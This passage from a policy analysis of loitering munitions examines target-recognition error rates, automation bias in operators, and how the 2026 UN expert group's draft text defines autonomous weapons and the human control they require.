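| Software finds every military vehicle | 5 | 4 | 44% | 98% |
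| Software makes half as many false alarms per civilian vehicle | 4.75 | 2 | 30% | 99% |
| Only 10 civilian vehicles in the area | 4.75 | 0.2 | 4% | 97% |
| Military vehicles have left before the munition arrives | 0 | 4 | 100% | 98% |

Sending the munition somewhere with little civilian traffic reduces the false share from 46 to 4 per cent. Engineers would have to cut the software's false-alarm rate twentyfold, from 2 to 0.1 per cent, to achieve the same result. The accuracy figure hardly changes from row to row, and it is lowest in the safest case. Buyers and lawyers who look only at that figure will therefore learn little about the danger to civilians.

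The last row shows why time matters as well as place. Once the military vehicles have driven away, every alarm is false, and a munition that keeps searching will attack a civilian vehicle if it flags one. A commander can reduce this risk by limiting the flight to the time her information is likely to stay accurate.

Limits on the search area can make a large difference because these weapons vary so much in range and flight time. Bode and Watts give ranges of 5 to 50 km for munitions designed to attack people, and flight times of 15 minutes to six hours. A circle with a radius of 50 km covers 100 times the area of one with a radius of 5 km. An army can programme a long-range munition to search only a small part of the area it can reach, and several treaty proposals would require such limits.

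The same logic supports an argument that American planners have made to Manson. In a war at sea, they would declare a section of ocean hostile, give merchant ships time to leave, and then rely on software that can detect a ship but not identify it. This is reasonable if the civilian ships have left and the navy keeps its own vessels away. It would be dangerous in a busy strait that tankers and fishing boats are still using.

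The example simplifies by assuming that the software mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones everywhere. If the only 10 civilian vehicles near a base are tractors that look like armoured carriers from above, the software may flag several of them. A commander therefore needs to know what kinds of civilian objects are present as well as how many.

False alarms may also explain why two reports about Maven's early trials seem to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated a claim of about 80 per cent accuracy a week after combat trials began. But Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, writes that more than half of the detections in early use were wrong. Both figures can be true if the first is the share of objects that Maven recognised and the second is the share of its detections that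 were false. The trials may also have differed, since one account refers to the Middle East and the other to Somalia.

### People make these mistakes too

People misidentify targets as well. Kraus recalls the American drone strike that killed 10 civilians during the withdrawal from Kabul in 2021. Crews in Kuwait also misidentified three American fighters and shot them down during the Iran war. A member of the Maven team who had witnessed a deadly friendly-fire mistake in 2011 told Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot", and that a machine "can't be worse than a human".

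The first claim may be right about that incident, but nobody can check it without running the software on the same evidence. The second claim is overstated. In one set of American tests, analysts reportedly identified objects correctly about 84 per cent of the time, while the Maven software was correct about 60 per cent of the time. These figures don't establish how well today's systems perform, because engineers have improved the software since, and the reports omit how difficult the images were and how long the analysts had.

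Software can still notice things that people miss. During an American raid in Somalia, one of Maven's algorithms detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had spotted. Advocates argue that the same ability would save civilians, and one Maven team member claimed that the victims in Kabul would have lived if the Pentagon had put AI on its drone cameras sooner. Better detection would have helped if the crew had overlooked people visible in the picture, but it would not have corrected a false belief about who those people were.

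A fair comparison would test software and operators on the same scenes, with a realistic number of civilian objects and some places, weather and decoys that are new to both. Operators would need the time and picture quality they have in combat, and one group should work with the software's help, since many armies would use it that way. Both software and operators should have the option not to attack when identification is uncertain. The testers would have to report missed targets separately from wrongful attacks and include cases in which the object is easy to identify but the law forbids the strike, such as a surrendering soldier.

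The comparison would also have to count attacks. GZERO Media (2026) cites Manson's figures that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Suppose, with invented error rates, that people wrongly approve 10 per cent of 1,000 targets and a new system wrongly approves 5 per cent of 5,000. The error rate halves, but wrongful attacks rise from 100 to 250. If an army used the new system to attack the same 1,000 targets, wrongful attacks would fall to 50.

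Software may also make more uniform mistakes than people do. One tired operator may mistake a tractor for a tank while the next does not. If a thousand munitions carry the same network and it confuses a common type of tractor with a tank, they may all make that mistake on the same day, before anyone has noticed. An average error rate from a test does not reveal this risk, so testers would also need to look for types of object that the software repeatedly misidentifies.

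## Does an operator who can approve or stop a strike control it?

An operator who can approve or stop a strike controls it only if she can judge the target in time and her refusal takes effect. Most makers of newer loitering munitions cite the operator's approval as evidence of human control. In experiments, however, some people accept wrong advice from software even when they could have seen the mistake. Training may make this less common. Nobody appears to have published a similar test with people who operate loitering munitions, so it is uncertain how many mistakes their approval prevents in combat.

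### The argument that control has already weakened

Bode and Watts argue that automation has reduced human control even over munitions that officially have a human in the loop. They combined their catalogue of 24 munitions with case studies of the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. They concluded that control over particular strikes may have become "more nominal than meaningful" and identified three problems.

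It can be uncertain when and where a munition will strike and how much of the decision the operator makes. Many munitions that wait for approval also seem able to attack without it, and an army might start using this ability if it expected an advantage. Even when approval is required, an operator under pressure may trust the software's choice without checking it, or may know too little about the area to question it. Makers can also change how they describe a munition. Bode and Watts point out that before the UN report on Libya appeared, STM advertised the Kargu-2 as having "both autonomous and manual modes". Afterwards, STM said that the operator fully performed the drone's missions.

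Bode and Watts are also concerned about the use of these weapons against people and in towns. A person's status can change much faster than a tank's, so the operator has more to check.

Bode and Watts are also concerned about the size of the area at risk. They compare loitering munitions with inaccurate explosive weapons because nobody knows at launch exactly where within its range a munition will strike. They add that the Kargu-2 and the Lancet-3 can reportedly carry thermobaric warheads, which have a larger blast than ordinary explosives.

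The comparison with inaccurate weapons fits a munition that selects its own target, but it fits the Harop less well because an operator chooses the exact target before the dive. Over-trust is a more serious worry when software proposes targets to an operator, but the evidence for it comes from general research on automation, not from records of what these operators did.

Bode and Watts are more persuasive about working conditions. Advertisements show operators in calm, tidy surroundings, but a soldier who carries a munition in a backpack may use it close to the fighting. He could be as frightened as any rifleman, unlike a Harop operator in a distant shelter.

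Bode and Watts want a treaty to require that a person assess each target in real time and control the strike. The treaty would also limit how long and how widely these weapons can search, and keep munitions that select their own targets out of populated areas. Like the ICRC, Bode and Watts would forbid target profiles that represent people and allow only those that represent objects that are military by nature. They ask states to publish more about how operators exercise control and how armies train operators.

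Their most far-reaching proposal is to ban machine learning from the targeting functions of loitering munitions, because machine learning makes decisions harder to predict and explain. Most modern image recognition depends on it, so the ban could also cover software that only helps an operator recognise a vehicle, which might leave her with less information than she has now.

### What waiting can add

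Loitering can also strengthen control. If a child walks into view, a Harop operator can wait for the child to leave, or break off the dive and try again, while a gun crew cannot call back a shell it has fired. Bode and Watts themselves quote the drone researchers Dan Gettinger and Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote that loitering may help attackers tell fighters from civilians better than they could with mortars, rockets or small missiles.

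Bode and Watts reply that the people who launch a loitering munition know less about where it will strike than the users of those other weapons. This is true at launch, but sometimes the strike can still be stopped later. A fairer comparison would be based on what the attacker knows at the last moment she can stop the strike. For a shell, that moment is when the gun fires. For a Harop with a working link, it comes during the dive, when the operator has a recent picture of the target. For a Harpy without a datalink, it is the launch, which may be hours before impact. Waiting therefore increases human control when an operator uses the time to look, but reduces it when the munition waits alone and the crew's information gets older.

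A munition that loiters can give its operator more time to judge a target, but an army may use that time for something else. It can give her several munitions to watch, or tell her to strike as soon as the software finds a match. Bode and Watts also warn that automation can make an operator's job harder even when it leaves her with fewer tasks. She may have little to do until the software makes a mistake, and then she has to understand the software well enough to notice it.

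### Why people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that this bias can erode a user's ability to control an AI system meaningfully. An operator might approve a strike on a tractor because the software has labelled it a tank, which psychologists call an error of commission. She might also make an error of omission, such as overlooking a family beside a real tank because the software raised no alert.

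Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main dangers of military AI come from how people use and over-rely on it, more than from the technology itself. Human and technical failures are hard to separate, because over-reliance causes harm only when the software is wrong.

The largest experiment on the subject, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy. They practised on five pictures and learned after each one whether they were right. They then did ten harder rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft and some of its features partly or wholly hidden.

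In most of these rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice that was wrong half the time, and could then change their answer. The advice supposedly came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to over-rely on it. People who had got every practice picture right changed their answer after AI advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got none right.

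These percentages count every change of mind, including changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they don't measure how often the advice misled people. Participants also correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, barely better than guessing, so it may have been sensible for them to take advice.

A newer study bears more directly on control because it tested future officers and reported separately how often people followed wrong advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis covered only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to notice that the advice was wrong.

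| Group | Correct answers in practice | Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets | 77% | 8.3% | 4.4–12.1% |
| Civilians | 52% | 18.2% | 15.0–21.3% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, even after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source of the advice had gone through extensive testing, whereas testing made almost no difference to the civilians.

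Military training may explain the gap, but the study cannot show that it does. The civilians took the test in 2022, before AI tools became common, and the cadets were volunteers who received a little course credit. The cadets were also students of about 22 who had not yet worked as officers, so officers who have used such software for years might behave differently.

The paper also gives lower figures of 3.9 per cent for the cadets and 9.0 per cent for the civilians. These seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right, so the table is the better guide to what happens when software makes a mistake.

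Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make unjustified distrust much more common than over-trust. This figure probably includes many people who had agreed with the advice from the start. Each of the 236 cadets did five easier rounds and received AI advice in about four ninths of them, giving about 520 trials with advice. The cadets' percentage is based on 516 trials, so almost no trials can have been left out because the cadet's first answer already matched the advice.

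An operator who overrules the software is exercising control, but she may not be making a better decision. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead.

### What the experiments leave out

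Participants in both studies gave their own answer before they saw any advice. The operator of a munition that highlights possible targets may see the software's suggestion first, in which case she has no judgement of her own to compare it with. The experiments may therefore underestimate how often she would follow a mistaken suggestion.

The advice was also wrong half the time, and an army would be unlikely to buy software that inaccurate. More accurate software can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 200 correct suggestions in a row may barely check the next one.

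The experiments tested only errors of commission, so participants never had to notice a danger that the software had missed, such as a bus approaching the target. They could also answer only "friend" or "enemy". An operator has to consider civilians, surrendering soldiers and people nearby, and can postpone the decision.

Some of the differences favour real operators, who train on their own equipment, watch moving video instead of a single picture, and can often ask someone else. Others make their work harder, including tiredness, fear, pressure from a commander and the need to watch several screens. Nobody can tell from these studies which differences matter more, so the 8.3 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often loitering munition operators approve wrongful strikes.

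### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The Patriot can track and classify objects in the sky automatically while a crew supervises it.

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the two accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its "identification friend or foe" system, which is meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. Crews normally relied on the automatic settings, which made such an error more dangerous.

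The accidents show that people who can supervise a weapon may still fail to stop a wrongful attack. The accidents are weaker evidence of automation bias, because equipment faults and established procedures also contributed. If an army teaches its crews to rely on the automatic settings, a crew member who does so is following policy. Such procedures are among the earlier human decisions that DiNapoli thinks the loop terms leave out.

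Air-defence crews also have less time to decide than most loitering munition operators. The difference shrinks when a munition is already diving, or when an operator must decide about several munitions at once.

### Three munitions and one operator

An operator can quickly run out of time to review targets. In an example with invented numbers, three munitions each nominate a target at the same moment, 20 seconds before impact. The pictures take 1 second to reach the operator, and she needs 8 seconds to look at each one carefully, so she would need 25 seconds to review all three.

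| Munition | When she looks | Time left when she finishes | If it needs her approval | If she can only veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1–9 seconds | 11 seconds | She decides | She can stop it |
| Second | 9–17 seconds | 3 seconds | She decides | She can stop it, if 3 seconds is enough |
| Third | 17–25 seconds | None | The strike is lost | It strikes before she has finished looking |

An operator needs 1 + 8*n* seconds to review *n* targets. The operator has time for two reviews, which take 17 seconds, but not for three, which take 25. The Polish maker of the Warmate says one operator can control ten of them, but reviewing one target for each would take 81 seconds.

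If the operator runs out of time or the radio link fails before she can reply, a strike that needs her approval doesn't happen, but one she can only veto goes ahead and puts anyone near a wrongly chosen target at risk.

Requiring approval does not solve the whole problem, because an operator under orders not to waste munitions may glance at the third picture for the remaining 3 seconds and approve the strike. The strike would then have a human in the loop, although she had less than half the time she needed.

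The example also leaves out the time her answer takes to travel back. Adding one second for this would not change the result, because her first two answers would arrive at 10 and 18 seconds. The munition's ability to turn away matters more. If it cannot turn away in the last 4 seconds, the deadline becomes 16 seconds, and only the first review ends in time.

An army can avoid much of this pressure. It could add a second operator, launch the munitions at intervals or make each one circle until someone has reviewed its target. Circling uses fuel or battery power and may allow a moving target to escape. But when a munition is designed to wait for hours, its operator rarely needs to decide within 20 seconds, so a deadline that short often results from how the army chose to use the weapon.

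One attack may also combine approval with a veto. DiNapoli gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop for driving the car but only on the loop for keeping its distance. Similarly, an operator may choose a target and then only supervise the dive.

### How to tell whether an operator had control

An investigator judging whether an operator controlled a strike would need to know more than whether she pressed a button. The experiments, the Patriot shootings and the timing example suggest five questions.

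| Question | Evidence of real control | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the operator see? | A picture clear enough to identify the target and its surroundings | A blurred or narrow picture, or only a label from the software |
| How long did she have? | Enough time to finish looking while she could still stop the strike | A deadline shorter than a careful look, or several targets at once |
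| What else did she know? | Recent reports of civilians and friendly troops, and how often the software is wrong | Nothing except the software's suggestion |
| How often did operators refuse? | Refusals that match the software's known mistakes | Almost no refusals, although the software is often wrong |
| Would an abort have worked? | Tests and records of munitions turning away on command | A broken link, or a command that arrived too late |

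The refusal rate means little unless the investigator also knows how often the software is wrong. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. If operators refuse 10, they must have approved at least 90 wrong targets. If the software had made only 10 mistakes, the same 10 refusals could mean the operators caught every one.

A higher refusal rate is not enough to show control either. Operators who refuse 100 of the 1,000 targets may have stopped all 100 mistakes, or they may have refused 100 lawful targets and approved every mistake. An army can find out by including false targets in exercises and recording which targets its operators reject. It should tell them that false targets may appear but not when, or they will be more careful than usual.

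An investigator should also read the operators' orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army may instruct staff, through its procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. The main fault then lies with the commanders who wrote or approved those procedures. A commander is also mainly at fault if he assigns one operator more munitions than she can review.

The result of a strike is a poor guide to how much control the operator had. One operator may approve a target after half a second and happen to be right. Another may study the picture for a minute, check with troops nearby and still make a mistake. The second had more control, even though her strike went wrong.

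Outsiders rarely see the records that would answer these questions, but an operator-guided munition at least makes such records possible. Its control station could store the video and the operator's timestamped commands. If the link broke during the dive, the recording would also help show when the operator lost the ability to stop the strike.

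## How the draft UN text defines an autonomous weapon and the control it needs

Records like these could show how much control an operator had over a strike, but investigators also need a standard for how much is enough. The closest thing to an international standard is the set of "elements" that the GGE adopted by consensus in September 2026. The elements define a lethal autonomous weapon system, prohibit some uses of it and require human control over the rest. They are not binding, as Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported, but could become the basis of a treaty.

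The wording changed until the last night of the talks. The Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft report in July and a revised one on 3 September. On the evening of 4 September he proposed stopping the clock, which lets diplomats finish late without formally missing a deadline. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the talks ended in the early hours of 5 September. The UN's transcripts of the debate are unofficial and made by automatic speech recognition, so single words in quotations from the speeches may be wrong.

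### The definition, phrase by phrase

Under paragraph 25 of the draft UN text, an autonomous weapon consists of at least one weapon together with "functionally integrated technological components". The combination can identify a target, select it and engage it "without intervention by a human operating the system". This wording is from the mid-2026 version, as quoted by Sari (2026) in a legal paper on how autonomous weapons select targets.

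By 4 September "is capable of" had replaced "can" in the draft, and the Chair stressed that these words apply to everything after them. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that neither a system's main function nor its designers' intentions matter, and that the GGE had considered but not adopted proposals to make them decisive. Ireland had warned four days earlier that the words "designed to" would create a loophole. Under that wording, a maker could have said that it designed its munition for use with an operator and included the autonomous mode only as a reserve.

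To "identify" a target, a munition presumably only has to match what it senses with its target profile. South Africa wanted to insert "positively" before "identify" to add an element of certainty, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The change could have backfired by excluding the least reliable weapons from the definition, because a munition that often confused tractors with tanks could hardly identify anything positively.

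The phrase about human intervention covers a weapon that can strike without human approval. This seems to include a weapon that strikes unless its operator stops it, because it can strike while the operator does nothing. A munition with a human on the loop would therefore count as autonomous, while one that physically cannot strike until a person approves would not.

"Functionally integrated" covers systems made of several parts. Suppose software on a scout drone picks out a truck and sends its position to a second drone, which attacks it. Together the drones identify, select and engage the target, though neither does all three alone. The United States suggested different wording, and New Zealand was flexible on the wording as long as the text covered components that work together. It is less clear how far the system extends. A targeting network that feeds data to hundreds of drones might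 count as one component of the system or as something separate.

The word "lethal" caused a longer dispute because the Harpy and many other munitions are built to destroy equipment. South Korea proposed that the main sentence include "with lethal force" or a reference to causing death. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, Panama objected that the law of armed conflict also protects civilians from injury and civilian objects from attack. Subparagraph (b) is the compromise. New Zealand took "lethal" to describe what a weapon can do, so a weapon can be lethal even if a particular strike only injures people or destroys objects. The Chair's remarks on 4 September support this view, since he said that capability also governs the manner of engagement. A munition that can kill would then be covered even when it hits an unattended radar.

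### A group of targets or a class of targets

The definition in subparagraph (a) includes a weapon whose users determine only a set of potential targets or their characteristics, such as the radar signals in a Harpy's target profile. It excludes a weapon that engages a specific target, or a "specific group of targets", that people have determined.

Bangladesh, Panama and Colombia preferred "group of specific targets" to "specific group of targets". Bangladesh explained that their preferred wording would require a person to determine each member of the group, whereas the other might let the system pick individual targets within a broader category. The Chair had deliberately avoided "group of specific targets" because, he said, it would treat every member of the group as an individual target and make the word "group" superfluous.

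On 4 September he recorded how the GGE understood his version. A specific group is one that the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack have themselves determined, and his example was "a particular formation that the personnel identified". A class of targets from which the system chooses what to attack is not a specific group, and a weapon that makes this choice remains inside the definition. When he invited comments, only Turkey spoke, and it did not dispute his account. The account is therefore good evidence of what the group meant, although an oral explanation usually carries less weight than the words of a report.

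Suppose a scout drone films five armoured vehicles beside a bridge, and a commander launches a munition at those five, leaving the software to choose which one to hit. On the Chair's account, the commander has determined a specific group, so the exclusion should apply. If she instead orders an attack on any armoured vehicle within 10 km, she has named a class, and the munition counts as autonomous.

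The difference can disappear during the flight. If the munition needs 40 minutes to arrive, the five vehicles may have left and others may have taken their place. Most recognition software identifies types of vehicle but cannot tell one tank from another of the same model, so the munition would attack the new vehicles. Ireland raised this problem when it called the exclusion a loophole. Its delegate said that the operator's assessment of the target degrades the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack, and Ireland and New Zealand supported the idea. The Chair's explanation on 4 September contained no limit on time or distance.

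It also left a tension in the definition. A munition that recognises armoured vehicles can attack ones that nobody chose, even when a commander sends it against a formation she has seen. If the capability test is applied strictly, the exclusion would apply only to weapons that can do no more than follow an object someone has already marked, and the Chair's example of a formation would cover very little. He said that the two sentences must be read together and consistently, but did not explain how to do so in this case.

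### What the text forbids

Most of the prohibitions restate existing law for this kind of weapon. An earlier draft, *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), forbade attacks on civilians and civilian objects with autonomous weapons and allowed other uses only if they complied with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. The July draft also contained the ban on unforeseeable effects that the ICRC had welcomed. The ban appears to have survived, because on the last evening Turkey's delegate still listed that paragraph among those containing the word "must".

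This is probably the most important prohibition for loitering munitions. Under it, the same radar-homing munition could be acceptable on a 20-minute flight over warships but unlawful on a six-hour search of a coast with civilian ports.

States dropped a broader provision that had appeared in the December 2025 draft. It called on them to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully, and let them keep only the minimum number needed for training and for developing countermeasures. On 3 September the Chair told delegates that he had removed a paragraph which, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing and other issues. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already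 have. Armenia regretted that the revised draft did not address transfers of these weapons either.

In its January *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. It accepted the term "context-appropriate" control if states preferred it. The December draft required such control but did not make clear that weapons without it were prohibited.

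### Control and human judgement

The December draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By September 2026 the Chair and Turkey were speaking of "control and human judgement", so the final version may omit "context-appropriate". Britain had argued for putting control first, on the grounds that judgement belongs to people, while states put measures of control in place over their systems. African states disagreed, saying that judgement should precede and inform control.

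The timing of control matters more for loitering munitions than the order of the words. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a campaigners' bulletin on the talks, records that in 2025 the Chair asked states whether people could sometimes exercise control more indirectly, "for instance before the system autonomously selects and engages a target". If they can, a Harpy crew may have exercised enough control by the time it launches the weapon.

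His later summary of the agreed elements suggests that answer but does not state it. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, he describes control and human judgement as a requirement "to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict". If control is a means of obeying the law, a commander who could meet all her legal duties before launch would have a strong argument that she had exercised enough control. Article 36's demand for meaningful control over each attack does not follow from this wording.

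The drafts listed measures for meeting the requirement. Users should limit the types of target, the duration of the operation, the area and the number of engagements. The system must not change its mission parameters by itself, and people must be able to deactivate it. The version that Human Rights Watch (2026) discussed on 4 September also called for oversight by a "responsible chain of command", so that a person could assess whether the attack was lawful.

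Some of these measures suit loitering munitions better than others. Limits on area and time address the main danger, that the munition meets civilian objects its users did not expect. A limit on the number of engagements does little to restrain the use of a single munition that explodes once. The limit would have to apply to the whole group to restrain a commander who releases twenty munitions.

The rule on mission parameters would stop a munition from extending its own search or adding a new class of target. It would not stop a Harpy NG from attacking a secondary target that its crew had programmed before launch. It is harder to say whether the rule would have stopped the seven Russian V2Us that reportedly left their route to attack in May 2025. If their planners had authorised them to leave the route whenever they detected a vehicle, the drones did not change any parameter that a person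 had set. A very broad instruction at launch could therefore satisfy the rule while leaving most decisions to the software.

#### What states cut at the end

Human Rights Watch says that Russia, the United States and other states weakened the text by insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version no longer refers to the design and development of these weapons, or to ethical considerations. It covers only IHL, whereas earlier drafts covered international law as a whole. Supporters of the view that existing law suffices say that designers and testers exercise part of the human judgement behind an attack, so removing design and development seems inconsistent with that view.

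The text also no longer includes the terms predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The December draft left out a duty to make a weapon's effects predictable and explainable to those responsible for its use, the July draft restored a similar requirement, and states removed it again in the last hours. According to the Chair's summary, the text still requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances.

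This loss may matter less than it seems, because the ban on unforeseeable effects still gives armies a reason to test a munition. A commander cannot anticipate its effects without knowing how often its software mistakes a bus for a military truck. But the July draft also called for tests in realistic and varied conditions, which the ICRC wanted to keep. Recognition software can perform far worse when the view of the ground changes, so an army that tests it only over familiar terrain may sincerely believe that it can anticipate the effects when it cannot.

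#### Turkey's reading

Turkey did the most to limit what the text means. Its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard. The delegate also put on record that Turkey reads "must" as reflecting only existing obligations, and as applying to each state only as far as that state is already bound. On this reading, accepting the text does not mean accepting that its rules are customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The delegate applied the same reasoning to the legal reviews that armies carry out on new weapons.

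The Chair agreed to record this statement, which is not the same as endorsing it, and other states can still read the same paragraphs as more demanding. But Turkey made its support for the consensus conditional on this understanding, so other governments would find it hard to claim later that everyone had accepted a new duty of control. Russia made a similar reservation at the preparatory meeting. Its delegate called human control an important element in complying with the law but said states should decide the forms and methods of that control for themselves.

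### Four weapons under the text

No government or court has applied the elements to particular weapons in a published decision, so the answers in the table are based on the drafts and the Chair's explanations.

| Weapon | Autonomous under the definition? | Does it have the required control? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy in radar-homing mode | Yes | Possibly, if its users limit the area and time tightly enough | Whether someone must be able to deactivate it after launch |
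| Munition with operator and autonomous modes, flown by an operator | Yes, on the Chair's account | Yes, if the operator can judge the target and stop the strike | Whether a disabled mode is still a capability |
| Munition with terminal guidance, after an operator's lock | No | The requirement does not apply, but IHL does | Whether the software can switch to another object |
| The Zaporizhzhia drone | Probably | Doubtful | Whether people chose a specific group of tanks or only a class |

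The Harpy is the easiest to classify. Its crew supplies the characteristics of potential targets, and the seeker finds a radar that matches them. Even if planners launch it to destroy a particular radar whose position they know, the seeker can attack another that transmits first, so the Harpy still has the capability that brings it within the definition.

Whether the Harpy's users have enough control is much less certain. The original model has no datalink, so a crew cannot stop it after launch. If the text requires a way to deactivate the weapon on every flight, nobody could use that model without violating it. If commanders may choose among the measures according to the circumstances, tight limits on area and time might make up for the missing datalink. The phrase "context-appropriate" favoured this flexible reading. Turkey's statement, which rejects any need for constant, direct control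 at every phase, also favours it.

The Mini Harpy shows how broad the capability test is, because it can either search and attack by itself or leave the decision to an operator. An operator who finds a missile launcher on her screen and orders the strike does everything that a Harop operator does. The Mini Harpy is still an autonomous weapon on that flight, according to the Chair, because the definition covers any system with the capability, whichever mode is in use. This does not make the strike unlawful. The operator's decision can supply the control that the text requires, and the label only means that the army must be able to show that control.

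It is difficult to decide what a munition is capable of. Its maker might deliver it with the autonomous mode locked, or sell that mode later as a software update. The text could mean that a weapon lacks a capability until someone installs or unlocks it. It could also mean that having the sensors and computer is enough, but then almost any modern camera drone might qualify. The Chair ruled out arguments about a weapon's purpose but did not address locks or updates. An inspector would also need access to the software to find out what a munition can do, and Turkey insisted that the text does not oblige states to share source code.

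A munition with terminal guidance is outside the definition if its software only follows what the operator has marked, because the operator has already chosen the specific target. The simple tracker that Russia fits to the Molniya works this way and cannot classify the shape it follows. A munition with more capable software might lose a marked truck behind trees and lock onto the next truck it detects. It probably falls within the definition because it can select a target that no person chose. The same applies to a munition whose software starts searching for a target if the radio link fails.

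If these munitions are left out, nothing in the elements would require their operators to understand the situation clearly or have enough time, even though a rushed operator may approve the wrong target. New Zealand wanted states to interpret the exclusion narrowly and not to treat it as an exemption from other relevant safeguards. The ordinary duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply either way.

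The Zaporizhzhia drone is the hardest of the four cases. According to the Ukrainian account, people chose one filling station and left the software to find the exact target there, most likely a propane tank. Russia could argue that the tanks at a single station are a specific group, much like the formation in the Chair's example. If planners had counted three tanks in a photograph, they would have determined the group, and the software would only have decided which one to hit.

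The argument for including the drone is stronger. Officials who read the code said it listed types of object that the drone could recognise and attack. If the drone had strayed to the wrong filling station, it could have attacked the tanks there just as readily. Its route limited the area it would search, but within that area it would have looked for a class of object. Under the wording that Bangladesh preferred, Russia would also have had to show that a person had determined each tank. The adopted wording might only require Russia to show that someone had identified the tanks as a group, and outsiders have no records that would show whether anyone did.

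The answer changes little for the legality of that particular strike, which depends first on whether the filling station had a military use.

### The American definition

Under the 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, a weapon system is autonomous if, after activation, it can choose and attack targets with no "further intervention by an operator". Sari points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so approval by a second computer would not count as intervention. The UN text adds "identify", but a weapon usually has to identify a target in some way before selecting it, so the two definitions should cover most of the same weapons. Both include a munition that attacks unless someone stops it.

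The GGE text most closely resembles the directive in what it excludes, and the two rules are almost the same. The directive has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that this category includes some "fire and forget" guided missiles, which use autonomous functions to hit targets that people have identified. Germany, which wanted a broad definition, noted that some delegations feared that excluding fire-and-forget systems would make the definition too narrow, and thought Brazil's proposal might help.

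The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to engage only targets that an operator has selected, whereas the GGE chose not to make purpose decisive in the UN text. If a munition's maker intends it for use with an operator but it can also attack alone, an American official might class it as semi-autonomous because of that intention, or as autonomous because of what it can do. According to the Chair, its classification under the UN text depends only on what it can do.

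The directive asks for "appropriate" human judgement, whereas the UN text requires both judgement and control. Its drafts set out measures for both, such as limits on area and time. Reuters reported that the United States sought flexibility in the parts of the text about human judgement.

### The two rules that states left out

The ICRC asked states to add two rules to the July draft: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule that all others may target only objects that are military by nature. States left both out. Sri Lanka had also asked for an unconditional ban on systems that target people. The Holy See wanted to go further and prohibit any autonomous weapon whose use could be expected to cause incidental civilian deaths. That would be much stricter than the existing rule on proportionality.

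The missing rules would not have affected the Harpy, because an air-defence radar is military by nature and the weapon's target profile does not describe a person. They would not have applied to a munition with terminal guidance either, even if its operator had locked it onto a soldier, because both rules cover only weapons that meet the definition. The operator of a munition with two modes would have faced a new limit. If the restriction to targets that are military by nature applied to every autonomous weapon on every flight, she could not attack a civilian truck that soldiers were using, although the operator of a Harop could.

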